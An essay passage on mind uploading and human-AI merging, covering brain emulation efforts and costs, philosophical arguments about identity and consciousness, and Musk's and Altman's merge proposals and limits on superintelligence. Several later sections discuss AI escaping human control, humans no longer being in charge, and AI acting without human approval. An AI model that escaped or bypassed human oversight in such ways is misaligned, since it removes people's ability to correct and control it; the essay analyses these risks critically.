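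In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The brain model supplied only high-level signals, such as when to walk or turn, while separate programs written by other researchers moved the legs. Engineers could have made the same body walk without a brain model, so the walking is poor evidence that Eon had copied the fly.

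Worm modellers have tried adding more detail to each neuron. Zhao and colleagues (2024) built BAAIWorm, which simulates 136 of the worm's neurons, its muscles and the fluid around it. The virtual worm wriggles towards food. They tuned the strengths of the connections between its neurons until it behaved properly, because nobody has measured all of those strengths in a real worm.

At the scale of the mouse, researchers have so far only approximated a typical brain. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and Japanese universities simulated a mouse cortex of about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the supercomputer Fugaku. They generated the connections from statistics about many mice, so the simulation doesn't reproduce the cortex of any individual mouse. It shows that existing supercomputers can run a model of this size. Uploading, however, would require capturing the details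 that make one brain differ from another, and whether the copy would be the same person is a further question.

### Roadmaps and prices

Sandberg and his fellow philosopher Nick Bostrom published the first detailed plan, *Whole Brain Emulation*, in 2008. They estimated how much computing power it would take to emulate a human brain at different levels of detail, and when a million dollars would buy that much. Simulating simple firing neurons would take 10^18 operations per second, which they expected a million dollars to buy by 2019. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each part of a cell would take 10^22, by 2033, and including its chemistry would take 10^25, by 2044. The 2019 date was too early, as Frontier, the first American supercomputer to reach 10^18, arrived in 2022 and cost about $600 million. They did not know which level of detail would be enough, and nobody knows now. The most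 detailed of these three levels would take ten million times as much computing power as the simplest.

More recent plans concentrate on mapping. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, put the cost of a whole mouse connectome at $7.5 billion to $21.7 billion, mostly to pay people to correct mistakes in the automatic tracing. At the same price per neuron, a human connectome would cost about $9 trillion to $27 trillion. The research organisation E11 Bio labels neurons with molecular barcodes so that software can recognise the same cell from one image to the next. It hopes to cut the cost of a mouse connectome to about $100 million. A human one would then cost around $120 billion, roughly as much as building the International Space Station.

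AI could make the tracing much cheaper, since correcting it is a well-specified task of the kind AI now does well. Measuring what the neurons do is harder to speed up. The team that mapped the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex first recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched films. They could do this because the mouse had been genetically engineered so that its neurons glowed when they fired. They then killed the mouse and cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices. To upload a human, someone would have to collect comparable recordings across a whole living brain or learn to infer them from its structure after death, and nobody has yet managed to infer them even for the worm.

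## Would a person who became a machine still be the same person?

Engineers are far from being able to copy a brain, but suppose they built a perfect emulation of a woman named Anna. It has her memories and her sense of humour, and it insists that it is Anna. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides the question of whether she has survived into two. The first is whether the emulation is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it. The second is whether it is Anna, so that she is the one who wakes up. The emulation could be conscious and exactly like Anna but still be somebody else, just as two identical coins are still two coins.

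### Patternism

Moravec, Kurzweil and Goertzel think that a person could survive as a machine because they accept patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of organisation and survives wherever that pattern continues. In *Mind Children*, Moravec identified a person with the process going on in their head and body, and called the rest "mere jelly". *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir 2024) quotes Kurzweil's version, "I am principally a pattern that persists in time". Kurzweil compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts although the water keeps changing. Goertzel's 2006 book *The Hidden Pattern* treats a mind as the patterns in an intelligent system, whatever the system is made of.

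The best evidence for patternism is that people carry on living while their bodies replace much of their matter, so a person evidently doesn't need to keep the same atoms. But the brain keeps working while its atoms are replaced a few at a time, and most of its neurons last a lifetime. Metabolism is therefore a good precedent for replacing a brain slowly, but a poor one for scanning it and starting a copy elsewhere.

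Most patternists think survival takes more than resemblance. Weir cites a transhumanist guide according to which people survive if their memories, values and dispositions continue and their earlier stages help to cause the later ones. Without the causal condition, a chance duplicate of Anna on another planet would be Anna. Philosophers call this a psychological view of identity. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34 per cent leaned towards such a view and 17 per cent towards a biological one, on which a person survives only if the brain or the organism does. Another 12 per cent thought identity was a further fact, beyond body and psychology.

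The survey also included a question about a teleporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Of the respondents, 38 per cent chose survival and 31 per cent chose death. Even among supporters of the psychological view, 22 per cent chose death. The 2020 edition included a question about uploading itself, and more than half of the respondents chose death, while a little over a quarter chose survival.

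### One neuron at a time

Moravec imagined a robot surgeon operating on a patient who is awake. The surgeon programs a computer to imitate a thin layer of the patient's brain and gives him a button that switches between the layer and its imitation. When he can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end the skull is empty and the computer does all the thinking.

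Chalmers turns a similar case into an argument. Each month, surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man's brain with silicon circuits that do exactly the same job, until after 100 months nothing biological is left. The argument has two premises:

1. After each replacement, he is the same person as he was the month before.
2. If that is true of every replacement, the person at the end is the person who began.

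Premise 2 is the rule that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*, so the argument depends on premise 1. Anyone who denies premise 1 has to say which 1 per cent step ended the man's life. Chalmers can then divide that step into smaller ones until each involves a single neuron, and people lose neurons all the time without dying of it.

A sceptic can reply that survival comes in degrees, so the original person gradually gives way to someone else. Chalmers answers that ordinary changes in the brain might then be slowly killing everybody. He also argues that if no small replacement interrupts consciousness, one stream of consciousness runs through the whole process, and a person whose stream never breaks has survived. This is more convincing than counting percentages, but it assumes that a chip doing a neuron's job also supports experience.

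If surgeons can safely replace a brain over 100 months, they might be able to do it in an hour, or all at once. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who are optimistic about uploading, argue that speed makes no difference. They imagine replacing 1,000 neurons a second, which would take about 1,000 days, and then going faster and faster. They argue that any cut-off between that pace and an instant would be arbitrary, and that replacing every neuron at once is no different from scanning the brain and building a copy elsewhere.

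Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects. A car that gets new parts over twenty years is still the same car, but if mechanics throw away every part in one day and assemble the same model from new ones, the owner has a new car. Weber explains the difference by what causes each later state of the object. When replacement is slow, those causes are mostly parts that already belong to the car, and each new part has time to become part of the car too.

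He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to settle. Replacing one part per unit of time leaves about 97 settled at any moment, replacing five leaves 85, and replacing ten leaves 70. At 34 per unit, the whole object would be new before the first replacement had settled, so nothing would carry over.

The three units are invented, and it is unclear what settling in would mean for an artificial neuron that did all the work of the neuron it replaced from the first second. Weber also accepts that somewhere between slow and instant there must be a hidden cut-off or a range of cases with no definite answer. But in gradual replacement the old and new parts of the brain work together throughout, which they never do in a scan. This is a reasonable ground for preferring the gradual method, though it doesn't prove that a scan would kill the person.

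### Two Annas

Suppose a technician scans Anna, destroying her brain, and loads the scan into two computers. If having her pattern were enough to be Anna, both uploads would be Anna, and so they would be the same person. But the technician can switch one off while the other writes a letter, so they are two people, and neither has the better claim to be her.

The philosopher John Searle raised the problem when he reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. He asked which copy would own his house and be married to his wife if he made a million copies of himself. Kurzweil later granted part of the point in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he admitted that he might object if someone copied him in his sleep and then offered to dispose of the original.

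Intuitions about uploading depend heavily on whether the original body is still alive. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a psychological study, gave participants a story in which tiny robots replace a researcher's neurons one by one, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. The experimenters had the body die so that participants would not think about two copies of one mind. A reader who finds the story convincing might feel differently if the researcher's original body also woke up.

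The main theories of identity disagree about these cases:

| What survival requires | Gradual replacement | One upload, brain destroyed | Two uploads, brain destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same living organism | Survives while the body lives | Dies | Dies |
| The same continuously working brain, even if its parts change | Survives | Dies | Dies |
| The same psychology, with no equal rival | Survives | Survives | Dies |
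| The same psychology, which may branch | Survives | Survives | Survives as both |

If staying the same person requires a continuous brain or body, then neither of Anna's two uploads is Anna, because neither has one. But this requirement doesn't fully solve the problem of duplication. Surgeons might one day put the left half of a brain into one body and the right half into another, and then two people would each have a continuous piece of the original.

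Patternists can instead say that Anna survives only if her pattern has no second, equally good copy. Her survival on the first computer then depends on whether somebody in another building turns on the second. That seems wrong, since nothing in the other building affects what happens in the first computer.

Chalmers thinks optimists about uploading do better to accept branching, in which Anna survives as both uploads even though she isn't identical to either. The philosopher David Lewis kept identity as well by supposing that two people had shared one body all along, until they split. On his theory, the number of people in Anna's body today depends on how many uploads a technician makes next year. If the second computer breaks down a minute after the copying, the theory has the odd result that one of the two people has died, even though an upload with all her memories is still alive. Lewis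 conceded that what she could reasonably have wanted was for someone continuous with her to live on, whether or not it was her.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had concluded that identity is not what matters in anyone's survival. If one upload is as good as ordinary survival, adding a second can't make the result as bad as death. As he put it, "how can a double success be a failure?" On his view, Anna has reason to care that someone will remember her life and carry out her plans, but no further reason to care whether that person is her.

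Weir argues that the usual transhumanist case for becoming a machine is incoherent. Transhumanists want to become machines to escape death, which makes sense only if their own survival matters a great deal. But they think they can become machines because they believe a person is just a pattern, and on that view, if Parfit is right, their own survival matters much less.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa had suggested that someone who loves cubes and discovers that cubes are solids with six square faces should start valuing such solids, not stop valuing cubes. By the same reasoning, someone who values survival and learns that it consists of psychological continuity should value the continuity. Weir replies that someone who treasures amethyst because they believe it prevents drunkenness may reasonably stop treasuring it when they learn that it is ordinary violet quartz.

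The right comparison depends on why people want to survive. Someone who values her future because she believes she has an indivisible soul is like the amethyst collector. But many people who don't believe in souls still dread death, and Weir's analogy gives them little reason to stop. His dilemma is a stronger objection to the promise of personal immortality than to a more modest wish. If Anna mainly wants her research finished and her daughter looked after by someone who remembers her childhood, an upload could do that even if Anna is dead.

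### Schneider on enhancement

Copying is meant to keep a person's pattern the same, but Kurzweil also wants to multiply people's intelligence millions of times, which would change the pattern enormously. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider describes someone who adds a chip to improve her working memory, another years later to connect her to the internet, and then one enhancement after another. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks. In a recent article that Fortune quotes, Schneider warns that people may unknowingly end their lives by enhancing themselves.

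This is especially awkward for patternists. If survival requires keeping the pattern more or less intact, radical enhancement ends the person, but if the pattern can change without limit, it is hard to see what patternism rules out. Patternists need to set a limit somewhere in between on how much change a person can survive, and that limit should not be arbitrary, because it separates living from dying.

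The best answer is that people already survive radical change. A four-year-old becomes a forty-year-old with different beliefs, abilities and desires and hardly any memory of being four, yet nobody thinks the child has died. Chalmers therefore thinks a person would survive a complete overhaul if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. In 2012, Goertzel proposed a similar test, in which a later mind counts as a version of an earlier one if, at every stage in between, the mind experiences itself as one self and sees its own will as guiding the changes.

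This answers the claim that large changes are always fatal, but overlapping links can also connect a person to someone almost entirely different. Suppose an enhanced person keeps 90 per cent of her psychological connections from one year to the next. After ten years she has about 35 per cent of the original connections, and after fifty about half of one per cent. Each year's change is small, but the person at the end has almost nothing in common with the one who began. Parfit imagined surgeons replacing more and more of his cells until the result was a replica of the actress Greta Garbo. Each step is small, but hardly anyone would say that Parfit had survived as Garbo.

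The child also differs from the enhanced adult in keeping the same brain as it grows, while in the adult the artificial part takes over. Hutter expects that part eventually to make the biological brain superfluous, and describes this as a gradual way of being sucked into the virtual world. The comparison with childhood answers Schneider's worry well if the worry is that somebody dies on a particular day. It is less comforting to a mother deciding whether to begin enhancement, because even if she survives, she may stop caring about what matters to her now, including her children.

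### Chalmers's fading experience

All of this assumes that the machine at the end has experiences. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers argued that it would, provided its parts affect one another in the same way as the parts of the original brain. The argument starts by supposing the opposite:

1. Imagine a robot whose silicon chips are organised exactly like Chalmers's neurons, and suppose that it has no experience.
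2. Surgeons could turn Chalmers into this robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that do the same work. His behaviour would stay the same throughout.
3. Somewhere along the way his experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch a whole field of experience on and off. Nothing else in nature seems to work that way.
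5. If it faded, there would be someone halfway, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game Joe praises the bright red uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise and hears a distant rumble.
6. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. That is very hard to believe, so experience does not fade, and the robot is conscious after all.

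Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. He considers the objection that some blind patients with brain damage insist they can see. He answers that something is wrong with how those patients form beliefs, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

In Searle's version of the operation, in which chips replace a patient's neurons, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers objects that nothing in the patient's head could produce these horrified thoughts, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips do only what the missing neurons would have done. This seems right, unless thoughts can occur independently of everything going on in the head.

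The crucial sixth step rests on an intuition that a rational conscious being can't be so badly wrong about its own experience. All the evidence for that intuition comes from people with ordinary brains, mostly from what they say. Joe would say the same things whether or not his experience had faded. Someone who already distrusts the robot's reports has no obvious reason to trust Joe's when half his brain is made of the same chips.

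Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, disputes the claim that consciousness would have to either fade or vanish. He suggests that consciousness may have vague edges and that the brain activity behind it may work only as a whole. Replacement might then lead from a clearly conscious person to cases where there is no definite answer to whether anyone is conscious, without ever producing someone who clearly sees pink but calls it red. His objection depends on both assumptions, and neither is established, but they show that the argument has a gap.

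Chalmers also describes an experiment in which surgeons install a silicon backup for part of a person's brain and a switch that alternates between the two, much like the button Moravec gave his patient. If silicon produced different experiences, an apple might turn from red to blue and back without the person noticing. Chalmers predicts that the person would report no change, and expects this to be hard to dispute. But a perfect backup guarantees the same report whether or not the experience changes, so the experiment couldn't show which had happened. For the same reason, Moravec's patient couldn't detect the loss of his own consciousness by pressing the button.

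### Does experience need a living body?

Searle's main objection is that a simulation doesn't produce the thing it simulates. For example, a computer that perfectly simulates a stomach can't digest a pizza. He argued in The New York Review of Books that brains cause consciousness through particular biological processes, so there is no reason to expect a program that models those processes to be conscious.

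Searle supported this with a thought experiment about a man in a locked room who follows a rule book for shuffling symbols. People outside conclude that he is an excellent chess player, although he has no idea that the symbols represent chess. A computer running the same program would understand no more than he does. Defenders of AI have long replied that the whole system would understand, not the man. Searle found that absurd, but a brain somehow understands chess even though no single neuron in it does.

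Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but points out that a simulated computer is a computer. Wetness depends on what a thing is made of, while computing depends on how its parts are organised. Searle and Chalmers disagree about which of these consciousness resembles. Searle's examples make it seem like digestion and Chalmers's make it seem like computing, but neither set shows which it is.

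Searle and Kurzweil disagree less about gradually replacing the brain with hardware than about turning a person into software. Searle saw no objection in principle to artificial hardware that duplicated the brain's power to cause consciousness, so on his view a brain made of artificial neurons could be conscious. He thought Kurzweil had changed the subject by appealing to implants, because a working chip in the ear is hardware and Kurzweil's thesis was that people will become software. Searle would object to moving the pattern from the artificial neurons into a program on an ordinary computer, the form that would let people back themselves up.

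The neuroscientist Anil Seth has recently added detail to the biological view. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He makes the case to other scientists in a longer article, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* summarises one of Seth's reasons, which is that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too.

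This makes it doubtful that a simple chip could do everything a neuron does. If it couldn't, Chalmers's series of replacements could not begin. Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can have the right organisation. The principle could therefore be true without helping anyone who wants to be uploaded.

A programmer could in principle add metabolism to the simulation, though this would require a much bigger computer. To show that the upload would still feel nothing, Anil Seth must also claim that having experiences requires a body that is really at risk of dying. Many people find this claim natural because hunger, pain and fear help keep animals alive. That benefit may explain why feeling evolved, but something that arises for one purpose can later exist without serving it. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence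 and biological naturalism"*, a review, criticizes Seth for spending too much time on his opponents' biases and too little on their arguments.

Current AI has made this a public dispute. In a report on the biological view for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, De Weerd recalls that most people found conscious AI far-fetched only a couple of years earlier. In a 2024 survey that *AI and Consciousness* cites, 25 per cent of 582 AI researchers expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent expected it by 2100. In November 2026, Fortune contrasted two recent statements. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects that many researchers, perhaps most, will relatively soon regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says that AIs are not conscious and must stay that way.

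The outcome would affect uploads less than one might expect. Chalmers's argument covers only machines organised like a brain, and a language model isn't, so Anna's upload could be conscious even if Suleyman is right about every existing AI. If Shevlin's candidates are conscious, experience doesn't require a living body and the biological objection to uploading fails, but that wouldn't settle whether the upload is Anna.

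### Agar's wager

People may have to decide about uploading before philosophers agree on whether a person would survive it. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, treats the decision as a bet. A person who uploads and destroys her brain lives on with a greatly enhanced mind if Kurzweil is right, but if Searle is right, she dies and a machine without conscious experience replaces her. If she refuses, she lives either way, with whatever improvements a biological brain allows. Agar thinks that even someone who is 80 per cent sure that Kurzweil is right should refuse.

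Waiting to see how other people fare after uploading wouldn't help much, because the uploads would behave the same way whether or not they were conscious, as with the perfect copy that McDermott discussed. Agar compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose electronic assistant fills every gap so well that she never notices what she has lost.

Levy objects in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that nobody can avoid every action that might cause death, because too many ordinary actions carry some risk. He also thinks the risk in uploading is probably lower than Agar believes. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar accepted that a tiny risk isn't enough reason to avoid uploading, but maintained that this risk is substantial, since intelligent people who know all the arguments still side with Searle. Agar is confident that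 everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it for a small cash prize.

That comparison favours Agar, because Kurzweil is offering more than a small cash prize. Let a long, healthy biological life be worth 1, death 0 and a successful upload V. If the chance of failure is r, uploading is the better bet only when (1 − r) × V is greater than 1. With Agar's 20 per cent risk, V has to exceed 1.25, so life as an upload would have to be more than 25 per cent better than a long, healthy biological life.

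The bet is worse than Agar's version, which leaves out the possibility that the upload is conscious but is somebody else. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that the upload would be conscious, and 80 per cent sure that a conscious upload would be her, has a 64 per cent chance of surviving, so V has to exceed 1.56.

Kurzweil would say that V is in the millions. Agar replies that people don't value prizes in proportion to their size. Most would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average payout is the same. A healthy person whose enhanced brain already lets her live for centuries and learn languages with ease may have little desire for a vastly larger mind, especially if it might stop caring about her children. Levy answers that people with those enhancements may want more than we can imagine, but both Levy and Agar are guessing,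 because no such people exist yet.

Agar admits that uploading is the better bet for dying people at nearly any odds, because refusing is worth almost nothing to them. He expects medicine to extend life greatly before anyone can upload, so few candidates will be dying. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that this doesn't help someone who is dying when uploading is offered.

The method also matters. Chalmers would hesitate before a destructive scan but would be happy to have his brain replaced gradually. People who have arranged for a company to freeze their brains after death already face a version of this choice. Chalmers thinks that waking a frozen brain would be like waking someone from a long coma, but that the person would survive having it sliced up and scanned only if the optimists about uploading are right. Someone who doubts them should leave instructions not to slice the brain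 while there is still hope of reviving it.

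## Would merging keep humans in control, or would AI leave them behind?

Agar's bet assumes that anyone who refuses to upload can expect a long and pleasant life as a biological human. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have argued that refusing isn't so safe, because AI will overtake everyone who stays as they are. If so, people should merge with machines to keep some say in what happens.

### House cats and bootloaders

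Musk explained his version in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 2017 article about his implant company. He expected AI to far surpass humans, and said that his years of warnings had made no difference. Once it did, he thought, a small group might monopolise it, or it might escape everyone's control. He also thought AI was more likely to turn on people the more separate it was from them, and that the separation was mostly a matter of communication speed. Someone typing on a phone with two thumbs communicates so slowly, he argued, that the AI "is just going to go by itself".

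Musk's remedy was a fast link between the brain and AI. The AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, deeper brain structures involved in emotion and appetite. People don't say "my limbic system is hungry", and Musk expected them to regard their AI's ideas as their own in the same way. Everyone who wanted a link could have one, so billions of human-AI pairs would decide about the future together. Those without one would be useless, or pets "like a house cat", although he added that a house cat's life was a good outcome. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, from 2018, he made a gloomier comparison to gorillas and chimpanzees, which survive in small parts of a world that humans, a cleverer primate, have taken over.

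Altman made a similar case in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge". *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes his view that people can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.) Altman reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better to form one team. He thought the merge had already begun with phones and social media, and might continue through electrodes in the brain or just close friendship with a chatbot.

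A merge defined that broadly is almost certain to happen, but it offers very little, because being friends with a superintelligence would not give anyone control of it. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, added that Altman's plan assumes the machines will want to bring people with them.

### Which comes first?

Chalmers describes four outcomes for humans: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Altman's picture of humans as a bootloader matches extinction, Musk's picture of them as house cats matches inferiority, and merging is integration. In isolation, humans and AIs live apart, perhaps in separate virtual worlds. Chalmers finds this unattractive because it means turning away from progress elsewhere. He thinks inferiority may be unworkable, since the machines will almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and that it threatens to make human lives much less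 significant. He would rather be a peer of the machines, so he favours integration too.

People could merge with AI before or after it becomes superintelligent, and Musk's argument has a problem in either case. If superintelligent AI comes first, people can merge with it only if its goals include enhancing them. But engineers who could give an AI that goal could presumably also build one that treated unenhanced people well. People who disliked being inferior to the AI might still want to merge, but they would not need to do so for protection.

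If enhancement comes before superintelligence, people don't have to depend on a superintelligence's goodwill, but this requires brain technology to develop faster than AI. Chalmers thought it entirely possible that AI built without any human basis would come first. Musk also saw the problem in 2017, saying that nobody should develop digital superintelligence too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface.

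Implants have fallen behind in the race with AI. In 2017 Musk thought people without disabilities would be able to use them in eight to ten years, by 2027 at the latest, but Neuralink's first trial still accepts no healthy volunteers. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) reported that he hoped to put a device in a human skull in 2020, but the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, didn't get his until January 2024. Kenneth Shepard, a researcher at Columbia University, told Axios that regulators approve an implant only if its benefits far outweigh the risks of surgery. That is hard to show for a healthy person.

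*The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes Arbaugh as having AI "fused right into his brain". This is an exaggeration. Being able to steer a cursor has changed his life, but he otherwise uses the computer much as anyone else does.

Musk now sounds less hopeful about control. In July, Semana's *Los humanos probablemente ya no estarán a cargo* (2026) reported his forecast that humans will probably no longer be in charge. By October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he was suggesting that humanity might count as a success if it launched a superintelligence that spread beyond Earth. He had long used the comparison of humanity to a bootloader as a warning.

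### Altman asks AI to wait

Altman has moved in a different direction. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reports that he was still writing in June 2025 that "the merge happens slowly". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Their reason, quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow.

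A week later, Altman said on a podcast that the limit need not last forever because "people will get smarter" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). In a Chinese transcript of the interview, he suggests that AI might get better at explaining difficult things, or that advances in biology or brain-computer interfaces might raise human ability. He also said the AI industry had been wrong to offer people abundance in exchange for their freedom, as if they wanted to be contented pets.

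This reverses the argument of "The Merge". In 2017 Altman wanted people to change because he thought they could not hold AI back. He now wants companies to hold it back while people catch up, which they might do with implants or in other ways. If the limits work, AI will not leave people behind, and they will have much less reason to merge in a hurry.

It is far from clear that the limits would work. Ben Horowitz, one of the podcast's hosts, told Altman that no company can stop by itself, and Altman replied that he was talking to the other laboratories. Sanders reports that Altman wants governments to set the limit, whereas Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he wants the laboratories to agree on it. Faisal points out that the November proposal has no first threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. But companies have shown they can slow down a little.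 OpenAI says it paused training on its most capable models in September for safety reviews, and Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks. Making people much smarter could take decades, and a six-week pause is weak evidence that rivals could wait that long.

Measurement is another difficulty. OpenAI wants to track AI's progress using "perplexity", a score of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people were already worse at this than quite small language models, which nobody would call more intelligent than a person. Perplexity may be useful for comparing one model with another, but it can't show how far AI is ahead of people.

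A limit on AI relative to people also requires a way to tell the two apart. If half the population had AI working inside their heads, regulators would have to decide whether to count those people on the human side or the AI side. A complete merger would remove the boundary that the proposal depends on.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues for merging with machines rather than limiting the technology. It warns that limits would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and it argues that people may need to merge with machines faster to keep their grasp on the world. The warning is fair, but it does not show that merging would give people any control.

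### The human becomes the slow part

If a person merges with an AI and keeps a real say in what they do together, the AI has to wait for her. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much this waiting limits their speed. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed it in 1967 to explain why extra processors often help less than people expect. If a share h of the work must go through a human at human speed, and the rest runs s times faster than before, the whole job runs 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster.

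If a tenth of a job needs the human and the AI does the rest 100 times faster, the whole job runs 1/(0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 9.2 times faster. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | Whole job runs faster by |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the work goes through a human, and AI does the rest 100 times faster | 9.2 times |
| The same, but the AI is infinitely fast | 10 times |
| The same as the first row, but an implant halves the time the human needs | 17 times |
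| Only a hundredth goes through a human, and AI does the rest 100 times faster | 50 times |
| AI does everything 100 times faster | 100 times |

In the first arrangement, the AI spends about 55 minutes of every hour waiting. A rival company that removed the human would finish the same job almost eleven times faster. It might also make more mistakes, and in some kinds of work customers or courts would insist on a human. But wherever speed decides who wins, companies will be tempted to let the AI act without human approval.

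An implant helps most if most of a person's time is spent communicating. Musk described the problem this way in a speech in Dubai where, according to ITPro's *Elon Musk*, he said a computer can handle a trillion bits per second and a person about 10. Even the million bits per second that he has since predicted for implants would leave the computer a million times faster. When Wait But Why asked him about the difference in thinking speed, Musk agreed that a faster link would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct", which does not mean it would let humans keep up.

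Bostrom was sceptical of brain implants in *Superintelligence* (2014). Brain surgery can cause infections and bleeding, and healthy people can get most of the same benefits from devices outside the body. The eye already sends the brain around ten million bits per second, so the limit is how quickly people can interpret information rather than how much they receive. To speed up interpretation, engineers would have to upgrade nearly the whole brain, and Bostrom observed that a prosthesis for the whole brain would be an artificial general intelligence, which would not need to be implanted in a person.

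Musk was complaining mainly about output, so Bostrom's figure for the eye, which measures input, doesn't fully answer him. But the speed of thinking limits output as well as input, because an implant can't send a decision before the person has made it.

### What happens when people and AI work together

For a while, chess seemed to show that humans and machines played better together than either did alone. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost to Deep Blue the year before, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but with them he only drew 3–3, because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Seven years later, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters.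 Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than being strong at chess.

Vinge had called for tournaments like these in 1993, and for some years the results matched his hopes. But the programs kept improving, and eventually a player who overruled one was more likely to make the move worse than better. Correspondence chess still allows players to consult computers, and nearly all games at its highest level now end in draws.

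Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same pattern elsewhere in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. The result depended on who was stronger to begin with:

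| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The bird experts evidently knew when to ignore the AI, but the people judging hotel reviews did not and would have done better to accept its answer every time. If this pattern holds, each task on which AI overtakes people moves from the first row to the second. However, the experiments used older systems, and about 90% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among given answers. Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as text or images, where they can divide the work.

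Newer studies are encouraging for people who would otherwise work alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble and found that one person with AI produced work about as good as that of two people without it. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than those without the AI.

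Neither study reports how well the AI would have done alone, which is the comparison that matters most for whether people will be left behind. Goh and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in a trial with 50 doctors. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. With practice, the doctors could probably have got much more out of GPT-4. But if they deferred to it completely, they could at best match its score, and they would no longer be contributing to the diagnosis.

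For now, the research at Anthropic that METR assessed looks more like the bird photographs, since AI there still needs people.

### Goals instead of speed

A person might keep control by choosing only the goals and leaving everything else to the AI, as an airline passenger chooses a destination and lets somebody else fly. Picking one of a thousand destinations takes about 10 bits, which is roughly a second of human output by Zheng and Meister's estimate. The human share of the work would then be tiny, so by Amdahl's formula the AI could run at nearly full speed.

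Musk's comparison with the limbic system suggests this division of work, in which an older, slower part supplies the wants and a cleverer part works out how to satisfy them. He also argued in 2017 that an AI linked to the will of a large number of humans would bring about what they wanted. But the cortex often overrules the limbic system, as when a hungry person sticks to a diet, so the precedent isn't entirely reassuring. The cortex also can't leave the limbic system, because they share a skull and a blood supply, whereas an AI in a data centre could keep running without its human.

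If people contribute only goals, they hardly need implants, because they can type a goal on a phone. This reply to the bottleneck therefore removes Musk's reason for wanting a faster link.

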